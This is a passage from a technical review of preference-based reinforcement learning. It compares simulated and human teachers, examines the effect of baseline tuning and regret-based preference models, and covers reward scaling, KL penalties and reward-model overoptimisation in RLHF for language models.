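The same table is also a partial retest of QPA by a different group. QPA asks about segments close to what the current policy does. This is meant to reduce what its paper calls "query-policy misalignment", a mismatch between the behaviour a method asks about and the behaviour of its current policy. QPA did much better than PEBBLE on Walker-walk and somewhat better on Walker-stand and Cheetah-run, but worse on both Quadruped tasks and Humanoid-stand. Results varied widely between runs, so they don't establish how much the mismatch harms older methods.

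### Baselines that improved after tuning

A case from ordinary reinforcement learning shows how much a baseline's settings can matter. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, recount how the SiMPLe algorithm outperformed Rainbow, then the leading method, when each had only 100,000 actions to learn an Atari game. Rainbow's developers had tuned it for 200 million frames. After another group adjusted its settings for the shorter training, without changing the algorithm, Rainbow outperformed SiMPLe. The published gap had reflected both the quality of the algorithms and how poorly Rainbow's settings suited the test.

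Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, found similar reversals in offline learning. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, usually trying about 200 combinations of settings for each pair. On 49 shared datasets, they compared their tuned agents with agents trained using the original code and the published or closest available settings. IQL was behind another algorithm, BCQ, with the published settings but ahead of it after tuning. Behaviour cloning, which often ranks near the bottom in published results, moved to about the middle on the continuous-control tasks.

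The study also found that scores varied more across settings than across random seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. The figure was 83% after outlying settings were removed. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running more seeds therefore makes the estimated score more precise but does not correct for a badly chosen setting.

Even with careful tuning, the winning algorithm depended on which datasets were used. In about a quarter of random subsets of ten continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of the study's measures. B-Pref's rankings may be similarly sensitive to the choice of tasks, since it has only four.

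In the evidence discussed so far, the closest case in preference learning comes from Choi and colleagues, whose linear score function lost most of its lead after longer training. On their datasets, Preference Transformer, whose reward depends on a sequence of steps rather than a single step, also did only about as well as a plain reward network. This result doesn't show that tuning closed a published gap, because the datasets were new as well.

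Baselines can also differ in network size. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) describes its method as competitive on robotics benchmarks with baselines that have two to ten times as many parameters. It lists about 2.9 million parameters for Preference Transformer and 0.5 million for another baseline, NMR. If the larger model scores higher, its design or its size could be the reason, and only a comparison at equal size can separate the two. Learning with Inverse Preference Learning is sometimes less stable than with a fixed reward, because its implied reward and its policy both change throughout training.

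### Settings from other tasks

A user who can't tune on their own task can still borrow settings that worked on others. Omi and colleagues tested a simple way to do this. For each algorithm, they collected the best 10% of trials from a set of training environments, then took the median of each numerical setting and the most common choice for each non-numerical one. They evaluated this combination on environments they hadn't used to calculate it.

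An experiment compared default, borrowed and fully tuned settings for six algorithms, including IQL, on 25 held-out environments. Scores were normalised so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the average return of the recorded behaviour. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with a software library's default settings, 0.70 with the borrowed settings and 0.93 with full tuning on each dataset. Borrowing settings gave half the gain of full tuning without any trials on the new task.

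The other half is harder to get because the settings that matter most differ between datasets. For most algorithms, one to three settings account for much of the variation on a given dataset. On Atari games, learning rate had the strongest influence for every algorithm. On the continuous-control tasks, the most influential setting for BCQ was usually the discount factor, and for ReBRAC it was the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the data.

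The study also measured how much tuning is enough. On the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so an experimenter who stops tuning when the scores level off may still rank the methods incorrectly. An online preference method that uses 1,000 labels per run would need 25,000 labels for 25 trials, or about 28 hours of answers at four seconds each.

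These agents trained on ground-truth rewards or imitated recorded behaviour rather than learning from preferences, and Omi and colleagues chose the best settings by true return. Preference methods add settings for the reward network and, in the online setting, for the timing and choice of questions, and these may transfer better or worse. Benchmark designers could test this by fixing each method's settings on some tasks and running it on others without further tuning. Reporting this score next to the fully tuned one would let readers see how much of each result depends on access to the hidden reward.

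## Simulated teachers compared with people

A benchmark result from a simulated teacher can fail to carry over to people in two ways. Agents might perform worse when trained on human answers, or the methods might rank differently. Suppose methods M and N score 0.90 and 0.80 with simulated labels. If they score 0.60 and 0.50 with human labels, the benchmark scores were much too high, but the ranking was correct. If they instead score 0.80 and 0.85, the benchmark scores were close, but the ranking was wrong. Someone who uses a benchmark to choose a method cares mainly about the ranking. Most studies with human labels train only one method on them, so they can measure only the change in performance.

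### The same method with crowd labels and simulated labels

The most detailed comparison comes from Metcalf and colleagues, who taught one simulated body to stand, walk and run. They used the dynamics-aware version of PEBBLE from their group's earlier paper. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. In each round, 50 participants judged each of 200 pairs. They could choose either clip, a tie or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The reward network trained on 100 of these pairs. The simulated teacher was an Oracle that labels a pair a tie only if the two returns are exactly equal.

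The table shows normalised returns, averaged over each period.

| Task | Labels | Steps 0–190,000 | Steps 190,000–500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Human | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walk | Human | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | Human | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Simulated | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Simulated and human labels gave almost the same results while the questions continued. After the questions stopped, the agents trained on simulated labels did better on all three tasks, and much better on standing.

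These are averages over ten seeds. The ten runs for each task must have drawn their pairs from one shared pool, because the participants gave about 280,000 answers in total and labelling every run separately on the three tasks would have taken three million. The runs therefore don't show how much the results would vary with a new group of participants, so the small gap on running is rather uncertain.

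Participants agreed with each other more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. This counts against Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that people can no longer guide the agent well once all the clips look similar to the target behaviour, because the participants' answers should then have become more divided. On standing, most pairs had high agreement by the eighth round, yet the crowd matched the simulated teacher less often on that task than on the others.

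This pattern would also arise if the participants shared an idea of good standing that differs from the benchmark's. The score doesn't distinguish a different goal from poor labelling, because it uses the same reward as the simulated teacher. The walking task may show such a mismatch. In one frame of the paper's example, the crowd-trained walker has both feet off the ground, so it is running. Asking participants to compare the finished agents from both teachers would help show whether the labels or the score caused the gap.

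After the opening round, agents trained on human labels scored higher than those trained on simulated labels. All agents had behaved identically up to that point, so the crowd and the simulated teacher judged the same pairs. After 20,000 more training steps, the scores with human and simulated labels were 0.66 and 0.54 on standing, 0.87 and 0.69 on walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 on running. This early in training, a score near 1 does not mean that the agent could run. The human and simulated labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

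Metcalf and colleagues attribute the human advantage to ties, which the crowd often declared and the simulated teacher never did. This explanation fits B-Pref's result on Quadruped, where the Equal teacher beat Oracle. A run with the Equal teacher on the same pairs could test it. Ties might also explain why scores were similar even though the labels matched on only 58% of the running pairs, since many of the mismatches may have been on nearly equal clips.

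Training on the pairs with the most agreement did not reliably improve scores. On walking, the 100 opening-round pairs with the highest agreement gave a score of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs. The gap was smaller on standing (0.55 against 0.66), and on running the high-agreement pairs did slightly better (1.08 against 1.01). Discarding contested pairs to clean up a human dataset may therefore remove useful information.

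According to the paper's abstract, the results justify using simulated labels to develop methods and to run ablations, which remove or replace parts of a method to see what each contributes. According to the more cautious closing section, conclusions about algorithms may not generalise to people, mainly because of the gap after the last round. The evidence covers three related tasks, one learning method and the Oracle teacher. The study trained only one version of the method, whereas an ablation compares several, so the results support the claim about ablations only indirectly.

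The labels were also better than most projects could collect. Each label was the majority answer of 50 people, which is more reliable than one person's answer. Each task took about 100,000 individual answers, or 111 hours at four seconds each.

### What people compare when they compare two clips

All the simulated teachers described so far judge a segment by its reward, usually by adding it up. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge something closer to *regret*, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best available behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment $A$ with ground-truth return $G(A)$ is

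$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(G(A) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big).$$

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and two segments both start five steps away. In segment $A$, the robot takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. In segment $B$, it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, so a teacher that sums rewards considers them equal. Their regrets are

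$$\text{regret}(A) = -5 - (-2 - 3) = 0, \qquad \text{regret}(B) = -5 - (-2 - 7) = 4.$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula uses negative regret in place of return, the probability that the teacher prefers $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 98\%$.

The two rules can also give opposite answers. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a likely crash with a scrape. If the reward is −50 for a crash and −5 for a scrape, the first segment has a return of 0 but ends where a crash is unavoidable, so its regret is 50. The second has a return of −5, but a scrape was the best possible outcome, so its regret is 0. Oracle compares returns, so it prefers the car that is about to crash, whereas the regret rule prefers the one that was scraped.

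Something similar could happen on B-Pref's walking tasks. A walker that stands for 20 steps, then falls and lies still for 30, might earn 20 points, while one that takes 40 steps to get up and then stands for 10 might earn only 10. Oracle would prefer the walker that fell, although a person would probably prefer the one that got up.

To test the two rules on people, Knox and colleagues used a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move loses a small amount that depends on the road. They taught participants these values as dollar amounts, let them play, and then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

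They then measured how well each rule predicted the choices, after fitting a scaling factor for each so that the units of reward would not affect the comparison. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave. Regret is the better predictor, but neither rule predicts individual answers well. Ties account for some of this, because no model can have a loss below 0.69 on a tie. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which summed reward alone can't explain.

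The rule also affected the learned policies, mostly when labels were scarce. With about 18 to 90 human preferences for training, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With 181 or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than a random policy.

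Judging by regret is easy in the grid because a person can often see which moves are bad. But it requires some sense of the best behaviour, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge people will have less of in unfamiliar tasks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people to follow either rule made their answers fit that rule better, so there may be no single human rule for a simulated teacher to copy.

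In B-Pref, the teacher and the learner's model of the teacher both use summed reward, so the learner's assumption is correct apart from the errors that Lee and colleagues added deliberately. The benchmark therefore can't show what happens when people judge by something else. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. If people answer by regret and the learner assumes summed reward, the reward it learns for each step will approximate that step's negative regret. In episodes of fixed length, an agent trained on an accurate version of this reward could still behave well, because the best action gets 0 and every other action gets less. But the learned reward could look quite different from the ground-truth reward, so a low correlation between the two might wrongly suggest that learning had failed.

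### Avoiding the dispute with longer clips

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use simulated preferences to correct a hand-written reward. They would ideally label segments by regret, but regret depends on the best possible return from each state, which takes too much computation to find in their larger environments. They therefore have the simulated teacher compare whole episodes by return.

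If two episodes have the same start state and the same end state, the $V^*$ terms cancel when their regrets are compared. With predictable transitions, the episode with the higher return then has the lower regret by the same amount, so both rules give the same preference. In the grid example, the robot that walked away from the goal would have to walk back, and the detour would lower its return.

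The drawback is that a label covering a whole episode no longer shows which part of the behaviour was good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept this to get more realistic labels. Their episodes last between 100 steps in a small grid world and 5,760 steps in a simulation of insulin treatment. However, the equivalence only shows that two formulas agree on whole episodes, not that people follow either of them. The paper says it is unclear whether people would use regret to judge full episodes.

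### A designer who disagrees with their own reward

Whether they use sums or regret, simulated teachers rely on a hand-written reward that may not describe what people want. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) measured how well one such reward matched a person's preferences for a small drone learning to fly continuous vertical loops. The reward gives points for speed around a circle and deducts them for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands. The reward's designer compared pairs of 1.25-second clips during training and gave 1,000 usable answers.

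The person preferred one of the clips in 924 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the same clip had the higher reward in 561 of those, or 60.7%. Choosing at random would match the person's preference about 50% of the time. If the 76 ties count as disagreements, the agreement rate is 56%.

The 60.7% agreement comes from one person, one manoeuvre and one reward, on pairs that came up in training. The learner chose some of those pairs because its reward networks disagreed about them. Such pairs tend to be closely matched, so agreement on random pairs might be higher. Agreement might also be quite different with another reward for the same loop.

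Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward, which can't capture qualities such as smoothness, timing and visual impression. That is plausible, especially since the annotator knew exactly what the reward was for. But the disagreement also includes the annotator's own inconsistency. Someone who picks the clip they like less in one of five comparisons would agree with even a perfect reward only 80% of the time. Showing the annotator some pairs twice would reveal how large this effect is. Merk and colleagues also point out that a viewer can judge the drone's path but not its energy use or exact rotation rates, which are part of the reward.

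The agent trained on these answers still flew the loop in simulation and on a real drone. An agent trained with the same method also learned to fly a vertical figure of eight from human preferences alone. A simulated teacher could not have supplied those preferences, because there was no hand-written reward to compute them from.

Showing annotators the reward can make their labels more like simulated ones. In a study with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displayed each segment's return above the animation as a guide for close cases. The paper reports that most volunteers still preferred the lower return in some comparisons, because a segment with a high return can look clumsy. But if volunteers followed the number whenever they were unsure, they would give the same answers as Oracle on close pairs, where people and Oracle would otherwise differ most. Good results with such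 labels are therefore weaker evidence that a method works with ordinary human feedback.

### What simulated feedback leaves out

Human labelling has other features that few simulated teachers include. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) lists fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding, delay, growing experience and disagreement between labellers. It also describes response biases, such as choosing whichever option came last or giving the same answer repeatedly.

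Several of these differ from random errors because they depend on when or how the program asks:

- A tired person makes more mistakes late in the session. In online training, the late questions usually show the most advanced behaviour, so the errors would fall mainly on the clips that matter for the final improvements. B-Pref's Mistake teacher has the same error rate throughout.
- Someone with a habit of choosing the last clip would favour newer behaviour if the software always showed it second. The reward network could then learn to prefer whatever the agent had done most recently.
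- Two labellers may each be consistent but want different things, such as speed and stability. Pooling their answers produces contradictions that more labels from the same people won't resolve, while a simulated teacher has only one reward.
- People take time to answer and aren't always available. B-Pref spreads PEBBLE's questions on the arm tasks over 200 sessions, which costs a program nothing but would keep a person on call for the whole run. In Christiano and colleagues' work, one labeller's departure from the usual schedule disrupted training on a task.

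Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the effects of fatigue or response bias in this kind of labelling, so anyone simulating these effects would have had to guess their size. They still argue that simulated feedback, though insufficient on its own, should remain a core part of evaluation because it allows many cheap experiments and consistent, fair comparisons of methods.

### Do rankings of methods carry over?

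A direct test requires training several methods on both simulated and human labels, and such tests are rare. Merk and colleagues found that their method beat a standard version of PrefPPO when both were trained on simulated labels, but they trained only their own method on human labels.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests one method, VOTP, with both kinds of label. VOTP averaged 78.6 over seven datasets with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human labels. The drop was much larger on one walking dataset, from 108 to 91, or about five standard errors over five runs. Three of the seven datasets come from D4RL, where agents can sometimes do well with a wrong reward, so stable scores there would be weak evidence that the human labels were good.

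Choi and colleagues' button-pressing task provides a small test of whether simulated and human labels rank methods in the same order. The linear score function alone beat ranked lists alone with simulated labels but lost to them with one person's labels. The full method, LiRE, came first and the plain version last both times. The simulated ablation alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which part matters more for this person's labels. The change of teacher may not have caused the reversal, though. Even the plain version did far better with 200 human labels than with 500 simulated ones, which suggests that the experiments also differed in other ways.

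*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes PreferenceEKF, which tracks the reward network's uncertainty to choose informative questions. The paper compares it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and an appendix repeats the comparison with crowd labels. With these labels, no method that chose its questions actively did better than the same method with random questions. In Lee and colleagues' test with simulated labels, by contrast, PEBBLE reached higher returns on Quadruped when it asked about uncertain pairs. People may find such pairs particularly hard to judge, which would cancel out the benefit of asking about them. The two studies use different tasks and algorithms, so they don't prove that the type of label changed the result, but they are a reason not to assume that gains from active question selection with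 simulated labels will also occur with human labels.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) provides a labelling platform, crowd-labelled datasets and implementations of several offline methods, which is much of what a larger test would need. It warns that when human labels replace scripted ones, final performance can vary considerably with the number of annotators and the experimental setup. A reliable test of rankings would therefore need more than one group of annotators.

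Such a test requires fairly little human labeling in the offline setting, because one set of labels can serve every method that accepts a fixed list of pairs. At four seconds per pair, one person can label 1,000 pairs in just over an hour. A simulated teacher can then label the same pairs, and the experimenter can train every method on both sets of labels with the same seeds. Methods that choose their own questions, such as LiRE, would need separate labels. People would also have to compare the trained agents, because the ground-truth return doesn't measure things that people care about but the hand-written reward omits.

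## The same choices in training language models from preferences

Chatbot developers use a version of the same training loop. The agent is a language model, which writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the segment is a whole answer to a prompt. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers to get a *starting model*. They then collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt and fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, to train the language model to write answers that score highly under the reward model.

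The last stage includes a term that the robot tasks lack. A model that only maximised the learned reward might exploit its errors, so the objective contains a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of this distance. (Most papers call it $\beta$, which stands for the rationality constant here.)

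### Doubling the reward halves the penalty

If all learned rewards double and $\lambda$ stays the same, the objective becomes

$$2\hat r - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\Big(\hat r - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The factor in front doesn't change which model is best, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the coefficient. The formula for the best model, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, depends only on the ratio of the two:

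$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\lambda\big).$$

Suppose the starting model gives two possible answers a probability of 50% each, and one has a reward 0.1 higher. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the best model picks the higher-reward answer 88% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.33. If the rewards double, it picks that answer 98% of the time, and the divergence is 0.60. Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the formula's result. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt.

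Two reward models that rank all answers identically can produce different language models at the same penalty coefficient if one gives larger scores. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the one with larger scores is easier to exploit. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), early implementations adjusted the penalty to reach a target divergence, much as SAC can tune its temperature, but most modern ones keep the coefficient fixed.

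Normalising the rewards before subtracting the penalty puts reward models on a common scale. The blog post *ppo norm* (2023) argues that this is unnecessary because changing the penalty coefficient can have the same effect. This is true if experimenters tune the coefficient for each reward model, but not if they compare several reward models at a single value.

Recent papers normalise rewards differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation within each training batch, to compare reward models fairly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) measures the mean and standard deviation once, on the starting model's answers, and then tests penalty coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. *One Model for All* (2026) divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1. This leaves a standard deviation of 0.5,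 so a coefficient borrowed from a setup with a standard deviation of 1 would be twice as strong. Normalising by batch can also weaken the penalty relative to the reward during training, if the answers become more alike and their scores less spread out.

The best way to normalise may depend on the reward's scale. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) studied training for reasoning, which doesn't use preference labels. It found that normalising within a group worked well in every reward setting, while normalising over a batch gave more stable gains when rewards were large.

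Comparing algorithms over many KL coefficients avoids much of the problem. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient for its own algorithm and for PPO, then plotted the final reward score against the KL divergence. The two algorithms performed very similarly, although the default settings had been tuned for PPO. Rescaling the reward model would only move each run to another point on its curve. If the runs use different reward models, a common judge must also score all the outputs. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that the reward scores in its own results table are on different scales, so readers can't compare them across rows. Language models of different sizes are harder to compare even with a common judge, because *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) finds that the amount of divergence that is useful varies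 with model size.

### Endings and normalisation in one reproduction

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds per size and the same learning rate for all. Summaries from their best 6.9B model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The paper documents more than 20 implementation details, several of which concern the end of an answer.

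The reward model outputs a score at every token, but it is trained only on the score at the end token, which marks the end of the answer. The other scores are meaningless and almost always negative. In one example, the score is 0.65 at the end token and −1.83 two tokens earlier, so code that reads the wrong position gets a different reward. A common shortcut is to also use the end token as padding, which makes all texts in a batch equally long. Fine-tuning ignores padding, so it also ignores the end token, and the language model may never learn to end its answers.

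An answer without an end token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it −1 to encourage the model to finish in time, and they suspect OpenAI did the same. How much this discourages unfinished answers depends on the reward's zero point, which preference comparisons don't determine. Huang and colleagues therefore follow OpenAI in shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries average 0. But two sample summaries from a 1B starting model still scored −3.4 and −4.0 under a 6.9B reward model. A model with scores this low would get a higher reward by never finishing. Their trained models did learn to end their summaries, but the result could differ for a reward model with another zero point.

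They shift the mean of the scores but don't standardize their scale. On the validation data, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.66 for the 1B reward models, 1.36 for the 2.8B ones and 1.91 for the 6.9B ones. The penalty coefficient was 0.05 for every size, so relative to this spread, the penalty was about 40% larger at 2.8B than at 6.9B. Part of that difference may be justified, because a more accurate reward model can warrant larger gaps between scores. But the 1B models were the least accurate, and their scores still had a wider spread than those of the 2.8B models.

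*Reward whitening* is the only detail of the PPO stage that Huang and colleagues tested by switching it on and off. It divides the rewards of all tokens in a batch by their standard deviation but keeps their mean. The penalty is already part of these rewards, so whitening doesn't change its weight relative to the rest of the reward. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from models trained with whitening won less often, but they were also shorter, and longer summaries tended to win. Among summaries of similar length, the models did about equally well with and without whitening.

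Huang and colleagues don't explain why whitening shortens the summaries, but keeping the mean could be the reason. Suppose every summary has 30 tokens and earns 3 points at the end and nothing before, ignoring the penalty. The mean is 0.1 per token and the standard deviation is 0.54. After whitening, each ordinary token earns

$$\frac{0 - 0.1}{0.54} + 0.1 \approx -0.09.$$

Adding a constant to the reward for each token changes how long a summary should be, because the model decides when to stop. With this constant, a summary that is ten tokens longer must score almost half a point higher on the original scale to be worth writing. If the average score is negative, extra tokens earn points instead. *ppo norm* argues that PPO's estimate of future rewards can absorb the constant, but does not account for the model's control over when to stop.

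### Larger models as teachers

Simulated teachers for language models are usually other models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a separate proxy reward model learns from the labels, and the language model trains on the proxy. The gold model then scores the trained language model, so it supplies both the labels and the score, as the ground-truth reward does in B-Pref. This setup reveals *overoptimisation*, in which the proxy's score keeps rising with enough training while the gold score falls.

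*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models as teachers instead. One was GPT-4 with a single prompt, and the other was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from several models and prompts, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. The single-prompt teacher agreed with the majority of human labellers about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), but it was far more consistent. Its answers differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool.

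The choice of teacher changed the result. With human labels and with the noisy pool, more optimisation raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it. With the single prompt, the win rate did not decline, and best-of-1024, which generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, did much better than PPO. With human labels, PPO won 55% of comparisons against a fixed reference model and best-of-1024 won 51%. A researcher who used only the single-prompt teacher would have picked the wrong method and trained for too long. However, the experiment changed the judge together with the teacher, so label noise may not account for the whole reversal. An ablation suggests that randomly flipping labels is enough to produce some overoptimisation.

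AlpacaFarm also provides the kind of ranking test that is rare for robot tasks. Four methods that learn from preferences went through both the noisy simulation and the human version:

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

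The order is the same, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The paper's headline rank correlation of 0.98 also covers systems such as GPT-4 that Dubois and colleagues didn't train. Without those systems, it is 0.94. The gap between PPO and best-of-1024 in the simulation is smaller than one standard error, so the evidence for the order of those two is weak.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, varied only the label noise. They used AlpacaFarm's 7B reward model as the gold model and flipped either none or 25% of its labels. They compared single proxies with groups of five, whose scores they combined by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, no group overoptimised when the labels were clean. With 25% noise, the only groups that overoptimised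 were those whose scores were averaged. A test with clean labels would therefore have missed the advantage of the other two rules.

The size of the benefit depends on the measure. Coste and colleagues report that groups improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Like normalised returns, these percentages depend on the zero point, here the gold model's. Win rates against single proxies don't depend on a zero point, and noise hardly changed them. The disagreement rule won 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging won 57.8% of the time, about as often as the cautious rules.

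The rules for combining proxies also depend on the units of reward. Doubling all rewards quadruples the variance between proxies, so a penalty on variance becomes twice as strong relative to the average. Taking the lowest score requires a common zero point. If one proxy gives two answers 1 and 2 points and another gives them 6 and 4, the first proxy's score is always the lowest, so the second proxy has no influence. Best-of-n with a single proxy depends only on the order of the scores, so the units don't affect it, just as they don't affect an Oracle teacher.

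In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report that their formula for how performance depends on optimisation and the amount of preference data remains accurate under noise. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70B gold model. Even if the formula fits at every noise level, the best method or stopping point can still change with the level.

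### The same reward model with different scores

Software settings can change a result even when no training takes place. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, includes a tool that measures how often a model prefers the answer that a dataset marks as better. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran one model three times on the same data, changing only the *batch size*, the number of texts the program processes at once. The agreement was 42.9% with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with 2 and 48.0% with 3. (The model's name marks it as a cost model, for which a higher score presumably means a worse answer, so agreement below 50% isn't surprising.)

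Batch size shouldn't affect the model's scores, but the investigation found several ways that it or related settings could. Cutting off long texts sometimes removed the end token at which the model gives its score. Padding and small rounding errors also affected scores. For one type of model, batching itself was faulty, and five identical texts in a batch got scores between −1.98 and −2.74. The user had also run the model with the wrong *chat template*, the formatting that separates a person's messages from the model's.

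With the correct template and changes to truncation and padding, the model's agreement ranged only from 45.2% to 46.1% over four batch sizes. Interconnects still predicts errors of 1–3% in most results, enough to reorder reward models with similar scores. It suggests that models with larger average gaps between good and bad answers should be less sensitive, but the printed results don't show this. A much stronger model, with an average gap of 2.6 points, still varied by 1.1 percentage points over three batch sizes.

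### Where the analogy fails

The effects of segment length and discounting on a simulated teacher mostly disappear for language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model usually gives one score at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. A longer answer therefore doesn't automatically produce a larger gap in reward. The dispute between summed reward and regret also matters less, because both answers start from the same prompt and run to completion.

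In AlpacaFarm and in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the teacher labels the starting model's answers before reinforcement learning begins, so these setups have no counterpart to a tie threshold that changes with the agent or a schedule for asking the teacher questions. Systems that collect new comparisons during training would have counterparts to both.

A gold reward model is also a weaker standard than a robot task's built-in reward, because it is a network trained on preference data, with its own errors and an arbitrary zero point. Only human judges can show whether people would agree with a high gold score.

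The language model is already competent when reinforcement learning begins. If every answer earned the same reward, the penalty for moving away from the starting model would keep it there, so the starting model's score serves as a control, like the zero reward in offline experiments. In AlpacaFarm, human judges preferred the starting model's answers to the reference model's 44% of the time. PPO reached 55% when trained on human labels and 50% on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, but only 43% on labels from the noisy pool. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy pool for choosing between methods, and a consistent teacher for training a model that people will use.
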